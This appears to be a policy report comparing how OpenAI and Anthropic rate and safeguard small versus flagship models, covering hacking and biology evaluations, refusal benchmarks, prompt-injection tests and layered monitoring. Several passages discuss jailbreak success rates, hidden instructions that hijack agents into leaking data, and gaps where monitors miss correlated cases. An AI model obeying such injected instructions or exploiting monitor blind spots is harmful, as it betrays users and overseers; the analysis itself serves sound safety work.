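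Ordinary benchmarks would have been a poor guide to Haiku 4.5's hacking ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims to lower the entry barrier for advanced AI models* reports that Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 at operating a computer, by 50.7% to 42.2%, and slightly outscored it on a standard programming test, at a third of the price. Those results suggested it would hack about as well as Sonnet 4, but it solved seven fewer hacking challenges. A company therefore has to measure dangerous skills separately, even for a model whose general ability it knows well.

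### Small models reach the threshold

GPT-5.5 Instant was the fast model that ChatGPT used for everyday conversations in mid-2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (5 May 2026) was the first to classify an Instant model as High, in both biology and cybersecurity.

The biology evidence was weaker for GPT-5.5 Instant than for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 Instant beat the typical expert at virology troubleshooting, where the expert baseline was then 22.1%. It narrowly passed the know-how test, but only when refusals counted as correct. It scored below the experts on both lab-protocol tests.

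OpenAI tested the model's cybersecurity skills at a very high reasoning effort, where it does much more intermediate work before answering than at the low setting customers get. It roughly matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model two months older. It completed 10 of 13 simulated network attacks, compared with 9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 12 for GPT-5.5. An attack counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. OpenAI still considered the model much weaker than GPT-5.5 overall because it did poorly on long tasks.

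The company classified GPT-5.5 Instant using a high setting that its users don't get. This protects the company against underestimating the model, but it also means the High label describes what the model could do under favourable conditions. Someone using it in ChatGPT would probably have got less out of it.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, it wrote that smaller and faster members of a model family had received a High designation for the first time. That is hard to reconcile with the May decision, unless OpenAI does not consider Instant a smaller member of the GPT-5.5 family.

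OpenAI tested the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on 63 hacking challenges that an earlier model had rarely solved. Sol solved 96.7%, Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. All three passed the level that OpenAI associates with High capability. The order was much the same on a separate benchmark of 869 known software flaws, which a model has to turn into working attacks. In biology, all three scored above the expert baseline on virology but below it on published protocols.

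OpenAI ran its most demanding tests on Sol, but not on Terra or Luna. To check whether the family had reached Critical, it had Sol spend days looking for exploitable flaws in widely used, well-defended software. Sol found promising flaws but did not build a complete working attack. OpenAI applied that result to Terra and Luna as well because they are smaller and had done worse on the hacking challenges, which seems a safe inference.

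When the flagship succeeds at a task, a smaller model may still fail. The UK AI Security Institute gave Sol a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. SecureBio concluded that Sol could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Those results don't show how much Luna could do. Terra's score on the short challenges suggests that it might sometimes complete the network attack, as GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.5 Instant's trouble with long tasks is a reason for doubt.

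The gap became more important in September, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI could conclude that Luna fell short of Critical because Sol did. Now that Astra has reached that level, OpenAI needs separate evidence that a smaller GPT-6 model falls short of it.

By then, people could also use High models for free. OpenAI rates the August version of Luna as High in both fields, and that version replaced GPT-5.5 Instant as the default for free ChatGPT users.

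Anthropic's small models have changed too. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* gives the company's own scores for the October 2026 model. Haiku 5.5 scored 72.4% on a test of operating a computer, up from 15.7% for Haiku 4.5, and 39.2% on a test of command-line work, up from zero. These tests measure general ability, and such tests had been misleading about Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic also gave the new model the biology protections of its larger models, and CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* reports that it is the first Haiku with built-in safeguards for some high-risk cybersecurity requests. Perhaps Anthropic now sees its small models as potentially dangerous, or the safeguards have become cheap enough to add anyway.

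### How quickly small models catch up

The release dates allow a rough estimate of the lag between a flagship and a cheaper model with the same hacking ability. GPT-5.4 Thinking came out on 5 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Luna, released on 9 July, falls between them on the hacking challenges. If the ability of the best models rose steadily that spring, it passed Luna's level at some point between those two dates, so Luna was between 11 and 18 weeks behind. The same reasoning works for the other two cheaper models:

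| Model | Better at hacking than | Worse than | Lag behind the flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (5 May) | GPT-5.4 Thinking (5 March) | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | 2 to 9 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (9 July) | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July) | under 11 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (9 July) | GPT-5.4 Thinking (5 March) | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | 11 to 18 weeks |

The figure for GPT-5.5 Instant overstates what customers can get from the model, since OpenAI tested it at a higher effort than they get. All three figures come from one company and rest largely on short, self-contained challenges. Anthropic's small model was further behind in 2025. Haiku 4.5 was worse at hacking than Sonnet 4, which came out five months earlier and wasn't the largest Claude model of its generation.

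The lag also depends on the subject. OpenAI reports that Luna, its new cheap model, scored 55.7 on a test of how well models help clinicians, while GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, scored 51.8. This is weak evidence about weapons, because helping a clinician is very different from helping someone grow a pathogen. But it does suggest that a lag measured in hacking may be wrong for biology.

Luna's lag was 11 to 18 weeks. If open-weight models were six to twelve months behind, as the Financial Times estimated, Luna was more capable at its release than anything an attacker could download, so the argument about free downloads did not apply to it. If they were only a few months behind, as Casper estimated, Luna and the best open-weight models would be about level.

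If the lag is again 11 to 18 weeks, a small model would match the first GPT-6 Astra between mid-November 2026 and early January 2027. This forecast is weak because it rests on only two or three releases. There is also reason to expect a longer wait, because the Critical threshold requires long stretches of unsupervised work, which is where GPT-5.5 Instant fell furthest behind. Still, a company that plans to leave its small models lightly protected should probably expect to revisit that decision within months.

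### Many cheap attempts

A weaker model can partly make up for its weakness by being cheap. At launch, OpenAI charged a fifth as much for Luna as for Sol. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Take a small model that completes a network attack 20% of the time, the rate the UK institute found for GPT-5.5. Five attempts would give it a 67% chance of at least one success. At Luna's price they would cost about as much as one attempt with Sol, which succeeded 70% of the time. (This assumes that both models use about the same amount of text per attempt. Nobody has published Luna's actual success rate on this attack, and it may well be lower than 20%.)

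Repetition helps most when failure has few consequences and success is easy to recognize. Both are often true in hacking, because a break-in either works or doesn't, and an attacker who fails can try another target. OpenAI's list of cybersecurity threats includes moderately skilled people with few resources who attack large numbers of poorly defended systems, and a cheap model could suit them well. Someone trying to make a biological weapon can't use repetition in the same way, because a wrong instruction may waste weeks of laboratory work, and a novice has no easy way to tell which of five answers is correct. A small model is therefore likely to be a more serious problem in cybersecurity than in biology, even if it scores equally well on tests of both.

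Repeated attempts don't help with a task the model cannot do at all, because the formula gives zero for any k when p is zero.

### Models that stay on sale

Older flagships differ from small models because they keep the capabilities they had at release. OpenAI was still selling GPT-5 in November 2026, more than a year after it classified the reasoning version as High capability in biology. Free models have improved since then, so GPT-5 probably adds less to what a malicious user could do without it.

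An old model can become more useful to an attacker after its release, as supporting software improves. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or better supporting software might bring out abilities its testers missed. An attacker in late 2026 can connect a 2025 model to tools that its original testers didn't have, so the original score may understate the danger.

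Older models' trained defences do not keep up as well as their capabilities do. OpenAI tested how well several generations of its models resisted hidden instructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.697, while even Luna scored 0.897. Anthropic found a similar difference between its small models. Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 both handled more than 99% of plainly harmful single requests safely. But in longer conversations that drifted towards something harmful, Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some subjects, while Haiku 4.5 failed no more than 5% of the time in any subject.

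Newer models are not always harder to misuse. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on a jailbreak test, although OpenAI treats that test as only a rough indication.

A model's risk is the chance that someone breaks its safeguards multiplied by the harm that could result. For old small models, the chance is often high and the harm low. An old flagship could be worse, since it may combine an earlier generation's refusals with abilities that once qualified for the High label. A company reviewing its old models should probably start with its former flagships.

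Retiring an older model removes the risk of serving it, but providers promise customers some continuity. The reference page *Claude Haiku 4.5*, last checked in September 2026, lists the model as active and gives 15 October 2026, a year after its release, as its earliest retirement date. Haiku 5.5 came out on 7 October, so for at least eight days Anthropic was due to offer both Haiku 4.5, a small model with ASL-2 protection, and a successor with the biology safeguards of a much larger model.

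Classifications can also go out of date. OpenAI replaced most of its original hacking challenges because models had learned to solve nearly all of them, so a score on the old set is a poor guide to how a model would compare on the new one. Anthropic's decision on Haiku 4.5 depended on a comparison with models from 2025. Rerunning such tests on an old model with current tools attached would show whether the original decision still holds. This should be fairly easy for Haiku 4.5, since every test behind the decision was automated.

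## Which protections does a model need however limited its abilities?

Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 lighter protections because the model was too weak at biology and hacking to help much with a weapon or a serious cyberattack. That reasoning doesn't apply to harms that require no expert knowledge, such as encouraging suicide, writing sexual content about children, harassing someone or drafting a scam email. Even the cheapest models on sale are fluent enough to cause these harms.

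A similar problem arises when a model obeys hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file. The attack relies on the model following instructions it reads, and every useful model can follow simple ones.

### When ability matters less

The case for proportionate protection depends on weaker models enabling less harm. In the invented example with three models, the very weak model enabled a hundredth as much harm as the flagship, so its poor safeguards hardly mattered. The figures would be much closer for harms that require little skill, since a chatbot can harm a 14-year-old by encouraging them to stop eating whether or not it can find software flaws.

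The weakest-link argument holds when a weaker model can do as much harm as a stronger one, and in these cases it applies even if no attacker looks for the least protected model. A person in distress uses whichever model the app provides. When someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, the user is the victim, and the attacker may not know which model will read it. Good safeguards on the flagship don't protect a user whose app has switched them to a smaller model.

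The number of failures a model causes also depends on its traffic. Suppose a flagship model fails in one of every 10,000 sensitive conversations, while a cheap model fails in one of every 5,000 and handles five times as many such conversations. The cheap model then causes ten times as many failures.

A model's ability still affects the risk. A stronger model can probably write a more convincing scam or run more of the fraud by itself. The damage from hidden instructions depends heavily on what the model has access to. A model that can only summarise a page might mislead its user, whereas one connected to the user's email could leak messages. So a company has a decent argument for guarding a model less if it has no tools, but not if it is merely small.

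The objection that people can download models without safeguards for free also applies to only some protections. A professional scammer can use a model whose refusals have been removed, so a refusal from Luna may only be an inconvenience. But a distressed teenager, or an office worker whose assistant has just opened a document containing hidden malicious instructions, isn't looking for such a model, so its availability elsewhere is no reason to leave them unprotected.

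Small models may need more protection against ordinary mistakes than large ones. OpenAI found that its larger models tend to make fewer factual errors than its smaller ones. It also tested whether coding agents could finish a task without overwriting changes the user had made in the meantime. On complex tasks, its larger models generally did better than the smaller Terra and Luna.

### Refusals in large and small models

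OpenAI's own tests don't show that small models are reliably worse at refusing, so a company can't assume that its small models have the weakest refusals. In OpenAI's July test of trained refusals for severe biological misuse, with the outer safeguards off, Sol scored 0.943, nearly the same as Terra's 0.950 and Luna's 0.946.

Biology is a subject in which OpenAI trains refusals with particular care, so the everyday subjects are a better check. In August OpenAI published the new Sol's and Luna's scores on its default-behaviour tests, which count the answers that stay within policy, again with the outer safeguards off. The table also has the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, Luna's predecessor as the free default:

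| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | Sol, August | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |

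Sol and Luna each lead in four of the eight subjects. Most of Luna's leads are larger than Sol's, including the one on sexual content involving minors.

Updates to a model can matter more than its size. On sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.829 at release, 0.991 after an update in May and 0.939 after another in June, while Sol and Luna differ by 0.044. A company can evidently train a small model to handle these conversations better, though the June drop suggests that it has to keep checking the model.

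OpenAI picked test cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so a score of 0.93 doesn't mean that 7% of ordinary conversations go wrong. For a more realistic estimate, it took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, had the July version of Sol write a new last answer for each, and graded the results automatically. It expected about 8.6 answers in every 100,000 to break the harassment policy and about 20 to break the mental health policy. Those rates are low, but a popular product produces many answers. OpenAI made this forecast only for Sol, not for the cheaper models in the family.

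Independent tests cover more companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines Artificial Analysis' own versions of four public tests (Fortress, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with a new test of whether models still refuse when prompts use common tricks to get around refusals. For now it covers harms that almost everyone condemns, in areas that include self-harm and child safety as well as weapons and offensive hacking.

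A model that refused everything would score very well on a test of harmful requests alone, so the Index also measures how often a model answers harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. It averages the two rates, giving more weight to refusals of harmful requests. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' interfaces, where a provider's filters may also block a request, and runs open-weight models itself without such filters. An OpenAI model's place on the Index therefore reflects OpenAI's service as well as the model, and isn't directly comparable with the model-only scores in the table above.

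The first of the public tests has a longer record of comparisons between related models. Scale AI's *Fortress* has just over 1,000 adversarial requests written by experts, on weapons, political violence, and criminal and financial wrongdoing. Each has a harmless counterpart, to catch models that refuse too much. In September 2025 Scale AI listed these risk scores, where lower is safer:

| Larger model | Score | Smaller model | Score |
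|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | GPT-4.1 mini | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | GPT-4o mini | 48.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.9 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.4 |

The smaller model was riskier in two pairs and safer in two, and only the GPT-4.1 gap is larger than the margins of error. These models are old, but newer results are just as mixed. In its August 2026 ranking, F5 Labs scored Haiku 4.5 at 97.4 and the much newer and larger Claude Opus 5 at 94.7, where higher is safer. In a public contest run by Gray Swan in November, people tried to break 24 models. The hardest to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, which shares its name with OpenAI's cheaper middle tier. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time on Terra and 11.4% on the easiest model.

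So there is no consistent effect of size on refusals. Refusals differ much more between companies, as with the Claude and GPT-4 models on Fortress, and between subjects. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, put 250 requests to 20 commercial models, 25 for each of ten policies. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, while the averages by subject ranged from 24.3% for privacy and impersonation to 95.7% for misinformation. An AI system did the grading, and 25 requests per subject isn't many, but a gap that wide probably means developers had worked on some harms and neglected others. Impersonation is common in fraud, and a model doesn't need great ability to write a message in someone else's name.

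### Instructions hidden in pages and files

Size may matter more for hidden instructions. OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 family with known attacks planted in material that the model receives from its tools. On attacks made for web search and function calls (requests that a model sends to other software), the flagship, Sol, scored 0.910, Terra scored 0.946, and the cheapest model, Luna, scored 0.897, where 1 means the model resisted every attack. Terra did best, and Sol scored only about a percentage point higher than Luna. OpenAI doesn't specify whether any outer safeguards were on.

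All three models scored 0.999 or better on a second set of attacks, which targeted the connectors that link a model to outside services. GPT-5.1 had scored 0.649. On this evidence, a customer would gain much more from replacing an old model than from paying for a bigger new one.

But these were known attacks, and an attacker who keeps trying new ones is a more realistic threat. In the separate test that Schneier reported, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol, with Terra in between. Haiku 5.5 also did worse than Opus 5.5 when Anthropic allowed 15 attempts. These results agree, but two model families are too few to establish a rule. Much lower rates are possible. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 tries 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini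 4 Argon, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

If small models are easier to hijack and have the same access to a user's accounts, the proportionate response is to protect them more. A provider can do this through training or by limiting what the model may do without permission. OpenAI trains its models to follow a policy on when to ask the user before taking a risky action on a computer. It supplies the policy as text at the start of a session, so it can change the rules quickly without retraining, and developers can adapt them. A provider could set stricter rules for a small model than for its flagship.

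### The app and the developer interface

Most of these tests reach a model through the developer interface, or API, which other companies' software uses. The public mostly uses an app. An audit from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy and its Media Ecosystem Observatory compared the two. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, ran 420 attacks, each lasting several turns, on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, in English and French. They covered six of the seven kinds of harm in a proposed Canadian online safety law, and left out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons. An attack succeeded if the product generated the harmful content in full:

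| Product | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude (Haiku, through the developer interface) | 2% | low |
| Meta AI | not available | 5% |

Haiku, a small model, had the lowest rate, complying in only 1 of 60 attacks (2%), so a small model can be very good at refusing this kind of request. Some of the failures elsewhere were serious. Gemini's app produced usable details of an overdose in 2 of 6 attempts to get content that could induce a child to self-harm. ChatGPT's developer interface produced text that rationalised severe food restriction, also in 2 of 6. Claude refused every version of the request, and Meta AI blocked the exchange.

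ChatGPT failed over a third less often in the app than through the developer interface, but the audit can't separate the effects of the app's extra safeguards from those of the change of model. Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through the developer interface, while the app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5, the flagship at the time. If the smaller model caused the improvement, it was safer than the larger one. A cleaner comparison would run the same attacks on the same model through both the app and the developer interface, where the provider makes that possible.

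An outside tester therefore can't assume that a result from the developer interface applies to the app, even when both carry the same brand, and has to record which model answered each message. The provider can see this more easily, and should test every model the app may switch to, with the app's own safeguards on. Otherwise it could publish excellent results for a flagship model that many of its users rarely reach. The Safety Index's scores for closed models come from their makers' developer interfaces, so they may not apply to the makers' apps either.

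Meta AI protects people from low-skill harms in another way, with a classifier that blocks attacks before the model can answer. Steel and colleagues call the method blunt, but it worked in 95% of the tests.

### Who gets the cheaper models

ChatGPT gives free users small models, either by default, as with Luna, or after they reach a message limit, as in NBC's test. The app tested in the McGill audit mostly served a mini model. People who pay least, or who never look at the model menu, are therefore the most likely to depend on a small model's safeguards.

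These users are plausibly disproportionately children, since few teenagers pay for a subscription, but this is a guess, and none of these tests measured it. OpenAI does disclose that minors are a concern for both tiers. In August it introduced separate tests of how well Sol and Luna meet its stricter standards for users under 18. They cover self-harm, eating disorders, age-restricted goods, graphic violence and sexual content.

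Commercial pressure won't necessarily fix a cheap model that fails these users. Steel and colleagues point out that a product that refuses too much loses customers to one that doesn't, but a company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone, and often nobody else finds out. A company may notice complaints about false refusals long before it notices that its free model handles self-harm badly.

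Some of the protection for minors is also outside the model. When ChatGPT's age prediction indicates that a user may be under 18, OpenAI further restricts sexual content and gore. OpenAI describes this as a feature of ChatGPT, so a teenager using another company's app built on Luna would depend on the model's own training, any filters OpenAI applies to developers' traffic, and any protections that company has added.

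## How do providers divide safeguards among their models?

OpenAI and Anthropic apply some protections to several models and reserve others for particular models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family is the clearest example, because OpenAI put all three models in the same risk category but gave the cheapest model fewer layers of protection.

### The same question, sent to Sol and to Luna

OpenAI's first tier of checks looks for sensitive subjects in conversations with Sol, Terra and Luna. On Luna, this tier consists only of a text classifier carried over from earlier models. Sol and Terra have the same classifier, plus probes that look for the same subjects. If any of these flags a conversation, OpenAI sends it on for closer review. If someone asks Sol for help with a suspicious virus experiment and the classifier misses it, the request may still set off a probe.

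The slower reasoning monitor does the closer review for all three, and on Sol and Terra probes can also pause an answer midway.

If someone keeps trying to get harmful help, OpenAI may act against their account, whichever model they use. In biology, OpenAI worries more about persistent questioning than about a single bad answer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help as experiments go wrong. Account checks are therefore an important safeguard, and they apply to Luna.

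| Layer | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Topic classifier updated from earlier models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probes that detect the topic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probes that can pause an answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasoning monitor that can block an answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI says the safeguards differ because the three models have different capabilities. That reason is stronger for cybersecurity, where Luna was clearly weaker than Sol, than for biology, where Luna also beat the expert mark on virology. Luna's trained refusals seem no worse than those of the other two models. On dual-use biology questions, Luna scored 0.926 and the others each scored 0.911.

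How much protection Luna loses without a probe depends on whether the probe would catch dangerous conversations that the older classifier misses. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of them and the probe misses 20%. If the misses are unrelated, only 2% get past both. If the probe misses everything that the classifier misses, it adds nothing, and 10% still get through.

OpenAI's recall figures, which are the shares of dangerous test cases that its monitoring system caught, suggest that misses can be closely related:

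| Where the system looked | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| The model's answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" means that the system caught the case in either the user's message or the answer, it missed 5.2% of the biology cases and 19.4% of the cybersecurity cases. If misses in the two places were independent, those figures would have been about 1.3% and 5%. So when the system misses a case in one place, it tends to miss it in the other too. In cybersecurity, checking both places caught less than one percentage point more cases than checking the answer alone. The main argument for adding a probe to Luna is that a probe uses different signals and might miss different cases. But OpenAI published a single set of figures for the whole family, so outsiders can't work out how much safer the probes make Sol.

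The fuller set of layers has limits too, since the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity.

Models that share a monitor may also differ in how strictly it is set, which a table of layers can't show. OpenAI configured its safeguards for each model, and it reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its earlier models.

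### Claude models

Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each subject, so a small Claude model can have the same biology filters as a much larger one but lighter cybersecurity safeguards.

For biology and chemistry, the important label is CB-1, which covers roughly the abilities that the ASL-3 protections were meant for. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5 and all three Claude 5.5 models as CB-1 and filters their traffic in real time. The older Haiku 4.5 is the exception. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same filters as the older Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has broader ones that also restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm.

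| Model | Chemical and biological protection | Cybersecurity protection by default |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Lighter ASL-2 protections | No built-in safeguards for high-risk requests |
| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Real-time CB-1 filters | Blocks exploit development but allows searches for flaws |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Broader filters that also limit some research | May interrupt malware analysis and the checking of exploits |
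| Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) | Same filters as Opus 5 | Allows fewer defensive tasks than Haiku 5.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | Same filters as Opus 5 | Lighter than other recent models, but blocks penetration testing |

Anthropic gives Opus 5.5 broader filters even though it concluded that the model falls short of the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons. Anthropic is evidently willing to add protection before a model reaches the threshold. A company that waited would depend much more on correctly measuring whether a model had reached it.

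The cybersecurity safeguards vary more. In the system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes probes that run on all the model's traffic and sort it into three groups. Prohibited use is almost always malicious. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), which defenders sometimes need too. Ordinary dual use includes looking for such flaws. Anthropic blocks the first two groups on Sonnet 5 by default and allows the third.

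Anthropic says it scales its cybersecurity safeguards to each model's abilities and to how much the model adds to what people can already do with other widely used models and tools. Sonnet 5 has safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because all three are much less capable than Claude Mythos 5. In one test, Anthropic had models try to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, Opus 4.8 in 8.8% and Sonnet 5 in none.

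Sonnet 5 gets the same level of protection as models that are better at hacking, so the matching of safeguards to capability is fairly coarse, but it errs on the side of safety. With the default safeguards on, Sonnet 5 scored zero on the Firefox test and two others. These scores show that the safeguards block undisguised attempts, but not how well they would hold up against someone trying to get past them.

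Anthropic's safeguards for Haiku 5.5 vary by subject. The model scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher on four automated biology tests, and Anthropic gave it the same biology filters. It is far less capable at hacking than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of a set of multi-stage attacks and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, while a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 with its safeguards off managed only 3.3%. Anthropic therefore lets Haiku 5.5 help with more kinds of defensive work than Sonnet 5.5, but still blocks techniques that attackers are more likely to use.

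This division seems sensible, but it depends more on testing in cybersecurity than in biology. In biology, Anthropic assumes the model is dangerous and safeguards it accordingly, so a mistake in the tests would matter little. The lighter cybersecurity safeguards are justified only if the model's low scores are accurate. If better tools let Haiku 5.5 do much more than it did in testing, Anthropic would have to notice and tighten those safeguards.

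Two models can have the same kind of classifier and very different protection, because Anthropic can make a classifier stricter without building a new one. Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some harmless and low-risk requests as a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

A more capable model can have looser blocks than a less capable one. Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, showed the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model Anthropic had released. Yet Anthropic allowed some searching for software flaws on Fable 5.1 that it had blocked on Fable 5. Such searching helps defenders as well as attackers, so a company may reasonably loosen a block on a more capable model if it decides the original block was too broad.

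### One model, different users

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same trained model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable 5, whose classifiers pass cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Approved users of Mythos 5 can use much more of the model's capability, and the Firefox results show how large the difference is.

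Providers usually make safeguards proportionate by matching them to a model's abilities. Fable and Mythos have identical abilities, and their safeguards depend on who is asking. thezvi defends this in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that without Fable, everyone would realistically have been given Opus rather than Mythos. On that view, stricter safeguards let the public use a strong model that Anthropic would otherwise have kept back. The argument is persuasive for people whose work rarely touches biology, hacking or AI development, the three subjects that set off Fable's classifiers. It is less persuasive for a security researcher, who may get Opus most of the time anyway.

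Researchers like that can apply for fewer blocks. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved users fall into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
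| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of power grids and other critical systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants for higher tiers must provide more proof. An individual may have to show a passport and take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access must confirm, among other things, that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data, and everyone's data stays available for monitoring unless their organisation has an exemption.

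The tiers cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Pogorelec reported in October that security professionals could also apply for looser limits on Haiku 5.5, but the program's list includes no Haiku model. Perhaps Anthropic sees little need to include one, since approved users can already use stronger models.

OpenAI's trusted access to the GPT-5.6 models works in a similar way and still excludes the most dangerous kinds of help. Both individuals and organisations can apply for cybersecurity access, but the biology program is only for organisations.

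OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* distinguishes two levels of access for developers. Approval for Daybreak Blue covers a particular person or service using a particular model in a particular product. Specialist models such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical, require separate approval under Daybreak Red. Developers who want GPT-6 Cyber must also list the internet addresses they will connect from.

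Giving approved users special access makes their accounts the weakest point, because a criminal who takes one over gets the user's abilities without having to break the model's safeguards. Many of the conditions on access address this risk. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant login and forbids long-lived API keys, the passwords that let software connect to a model. If a company puts more people in its Red Team workspaces than its tier allows, all of its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down.

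An approved customer might also pass the abilities on, so Anthropic limits resale. A security firm with separate approval may use Claude to work on a client's systems, but the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because the risk that abilities will spread is higher. Testing the model cannot settle this judgment, which is about people and institutions.

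Safeguards that depend on who the user is work only when the provider can check the relevant facts. When it can't, permitted users can also lose access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

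### Differences between products

A model's safeguards can also depend on how people access it. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for developers differ from those in Codex, its coding tool, and apply only to models that OpenAI rates High or Critical in cybersecurity.

OpenAI may temporarily cut off a developer's access to the model if their traffic looks suspicious enough. It also blocks individual requests from organisations that have arranged for it not to keep their data. OpenAI doesn't say why, but acting at once makes sense because it has less to review later without stored conversations. Two companies could therefore send the same suspicious request to the same model, and only one would get an immediate error.

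Other businesses that sell access to a model can also limit the protections. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags for verified cybersecurity users, but Amazon's Bedrock service did not support it. Anthropic therefore restricted its verified-access program there to customers who already had an exemption. Cursor, a coding tool built on other companies' models, has a different limitation. Its *Cyber Safeguards* explains that when a team turns on verified access for a Claude model, Cursor has to turn off its privacy mode for requests to that model.

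Some protection comes from the instructions that a company adds to its own app. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests when Anthropic tested it with nearly the same instructions that its Claude app uses. With no instructions, which is how a developer might use it, the model did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about weapons. These tests left out some of the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in practice. Anthropic also advises developers to add safeguards, so the safety of an app built on Haiku 5.5 depends partly on its developer, which may have no safety staff.

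### What outsiders can check

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish safety reports for their small models. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 each have their own system card, as does OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant. Terra and Luna share Sol's card. A shared card makes the models easier to compare, but it can also make it easy to miss that an analysis covers only one of them. For example, OpenAI forecast policy violations only for Sol.

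Testing also differs in depth. For Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests and held no trials with human participants, since neither model was its most capable. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all of its models at the time of publication and so give a better view of the whole range than a card about one model, though it redacted parts of the August 2026 report.

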